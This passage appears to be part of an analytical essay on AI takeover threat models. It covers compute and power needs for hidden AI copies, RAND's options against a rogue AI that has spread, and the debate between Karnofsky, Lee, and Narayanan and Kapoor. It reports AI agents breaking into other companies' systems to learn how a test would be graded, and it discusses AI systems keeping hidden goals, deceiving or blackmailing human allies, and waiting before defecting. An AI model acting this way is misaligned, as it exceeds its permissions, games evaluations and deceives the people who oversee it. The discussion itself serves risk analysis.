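AI can also do some of the repair work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had corrected ten alignment failures. This is encouraging because human researchers working alone could fall behind if AI progress speeds up. But ten corrections are a small sample, and Anthropic benefits if its models appear good at this work. Someone also has to notice a failure before anyone can correct it, and then check that the correction worked. A failure that appears only outside tests could pass that check.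 If the automated researchers shared a hidden goal with the model they were repairing, they might fix its other faults and leave that goal in place.

### Machines that need power and repair

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face reached the internet and another company's network, but their weights never left OpenAI's hardware. If OpenAI had known about the attack, it could have stopped all of it by switching off its own machines. A human gang that broke into a company would survive having its electricity cut off.

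Large populations of AI systems are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much power. The 2025 example with 800,000 copies would need about 40,000 H100 chips, if each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the copies would use about 56 megawatts, as much as about 45,000 American homes. An electricity company would know where that much power was going. But a plot with only 8,000 copies would need about 400 chips and as much power as about 470 homes, and that hardware could pass for an ordinary small data centre.

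The largest training runs are also easier to regulate because they are concentrated in a few places. Shulman imagines rules that require companies to get approval from government inspectors before exceeding earlier training runs by more than a certain amount. But he worries that fear of foreign competitors would lead governments to set the standard too low.

Chips also wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faulty chips or faulty chip memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed per year, and half would have failed in just over seven years. Electricity would run out much sooner if people stopped working, since backup generators at data centres typically have fuel for only a few days.

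Replacing the chips an AI system runs on would require one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from a large network of suppliers. To operate without people, an AI system would need its own version of that network, including mines and lorries.

Robots cannot yet do most of this work. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most are arms that stay in one place and repeat a few movements. The number of more capable robots could grow quickly, though. RAND warns that there may one day be millions of robots that a software update could put under the control of hostile AI. The AI would then not need to build or distribute the robots itself.

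This dependence on human labour is less of an obstacle to taking power than to holding it without people. After a successful human coup, electricians and lorry drivers usually go back to work, whatever they think of the new government. They might do the same under an AI government. An AI system would lose their labour only if it killed them or drove them to a general strike.

### If the AI has already spread

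People can stop an AI by switching off its data centre if they know which one it is using. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND examined three ways the United States could respond, alone and at short notice, to a dangerous AI that had spread around the world. He found that none was likely to be reliable.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse would put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy a small device. But a metal building without windows would weaken the field tenfold, and large data centres might happen to be well shielded. One explosion would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other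 nuclear powers could easily mistake them for the start of a nuclear war. The pulse might also do more damage to people, who need the power grid, than to an AI with backups in protected places.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably impossible to do completely. Twelve organisations run the root servers, the top level of the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them are based in the United States. Even if all the root servers went down at once, other computers could use saved copies of the directory for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, many private links and the satellites.

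Vermeer's third option is to fight AI with simpler AI. One kind of program would multiply and use up the computing power the hostile AI needs, while another would search for copies of the hostile AI and delete them. Nobody has built these programs for this purpose, and they could get out of control too.

These findings do not show that people would be helpless, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. He expects these to work better than a nuclear pulse when people can identify the targets. He also assumed that the AI could survive without human maintenance, which no current system can do. His results suggest that people's physical advantage is large while an AI system runs in a few known places and much smaller once it has spread.

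People would also have to agree on whom they were fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to recommend a response to the president, and one of their main needs was to find out who was behind the attack. A government that blamed a foreign rival might retaliate against that rival and leave the AI alone.

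### Extinction compared with takeover

Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, had earlier studied whether AI could kill every human being. He describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). The three started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it.

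Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. The researchers thought that a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The other possible route to extinction was to produce several hundred million tonnes of industrial gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide.

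Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to carry on without people. Vermeer considers meeting all four requirements very hard but not impossible, and he thinks someone could create an AI that meets them, perhaps by accident.

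Extinction is a much harder goal than takeover, however, because an AI could control governments and armies without finding the last few thousand people in the mountains. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI could take control first and kill people later, when it could order some of them to kill the others. By then it would no longer need to hide its actions, and it would have as long as it liked to build machines that could replace human workers. Vermeer's list is therefore most useful as a description of what an AI would need if it attacked before taking power.

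### The sceptics and the human allies

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They reject the view of AI as a rival species, and think people can and should stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If they are right, making a model more capable does not automatically give it more power, because people still decide what to connect it to.

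Narayanan and Kapoor's view is a useful correction to arguments that assume intelligence already brings power, such as control over an army. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to break into other companies' computers to find out how a test they were taking would be graded, which "normal" technologies do not usually do. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that the agents had permissions and an internet connection because people had set up the test badly. Better engineering might have prevented the attack, but their view depends on people doing that engineering in time, everywhere it matters.

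Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, makes a more concrete case against the step in Karnofsky's essay in which AI systems "develop enough military technology and equipment to overpower civilization". He imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers attempting this. In most of the developed world, it would need a permit to build a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. It would have to hire thousands of skilled people, who would work out what they were making, and some of them would tell the government. On a remote island, it would first have to build a port and an airport, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make rifles but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

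Lee also doubts that fast thinking would help much with physical things. In replies to readers of another Understanding AI article, he says a million AI engineers might design a rocket very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. In his view, every simulation leaves something out, and only a physical test shows whether the omission matters. A supplier might also deliver a part that differs from its specification. One reader objected that architects get skyscrapers right without first building several that fall down. This objection is stronger for familiar technology, about which people have recorded a great deal of data, than for new weapons. An AI might need fewer tests than human engineers, but even a few failed launches would attract attention.

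The case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, only partly supports Lee's argument about secrecy. The sect built a plant for the nerve gas sarin in the early 1990s. Neighbours complained about smells, but the police did not raid the site until March 1995, two days after the sect had released sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed 13 people. So a private group with money can build a weapons plant in a rich country. But the plant never produced sarin on the planned scale, and the sect's attempt to mass-produce rifles yielded almost nothing. Although its members included chemists and engineers, the sect never came close to the strength of an army.

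Karnofsky replies in his Cold Takes essay that AI systems could work through human allies. They could deceive or blackmail people, or honestly promise to treat them well after the takeover. They could also give their allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money. The person who met the planning officials would then be a real chief executive with a real business. AI systems might also make a deal with a government, which could issue its own permits and keep its own secrets. Germany made a similar deal when the Treaty of Versailles banned it from having an air force, and secretly trained airmen at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from 1925 to 1933.

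Human allies could do the physical work that an AI without a body cannot, but any of them could reveal the plot, which has long been a weakness of human conspiracies. Lee thinks an AI would be bad at recruiting because it starts with no friends and cannot meet anyone face to face. The experiments in which AI out-argued champion debaters are evidence against this, although the participants had little to lose. An AI could also ask less of its allies by hiding the purpose of the work, so that many people could help without knowing there was a plot to report.

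One of Lee's readers suggested that an AI might not need allies if it controlled systems whose instructions people already follow. A warehouse computer could send parts to any address, and a navigation service could direct thousands of drivers into a traffic jam. Lee found the examples interesting but could not see how traffic jams and toy drones would lead to control of the world. They might help delay troops or officials on the day of a coup, but they would not make anyone obey a new government.

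The better answer to Lee is that an AI might not have to build an army in secret. Karnofsky expects people to run huge numbers of AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, and eventually to let them operate robots, drones and military aircraft. The AI systems would mostly behave well and wait. There might be scattered incidents, but he doubts that these would make the whole world stop using AI. He compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. Shulman suggests that the wait might end when a government gives an order to its largely automated army and the army does not obey.

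Permits and suspicious workers offer no protection in that case, because the factories are legal and everyone knows what they make. Lee largely accepts this, and thinks it plausible that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and other important infrastructure. Karnofsky and Lee therefore disagree more about how an AI would get an army than about what it could do with one.

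Under Lee's remedy, a country that kept people in these jobs would give up much of what AI and robots could produce, and it might fear a rival that automated the work. One of Lee's readers suggested making such a rule workable by having repair robots take orders only from an operator on site, who might control up to ten of them. Another replied that inspectors cannot easily see whether a robot has a wireless connection, and proposed instead banning robot hands as skilful as a person's, which inspectors can see.
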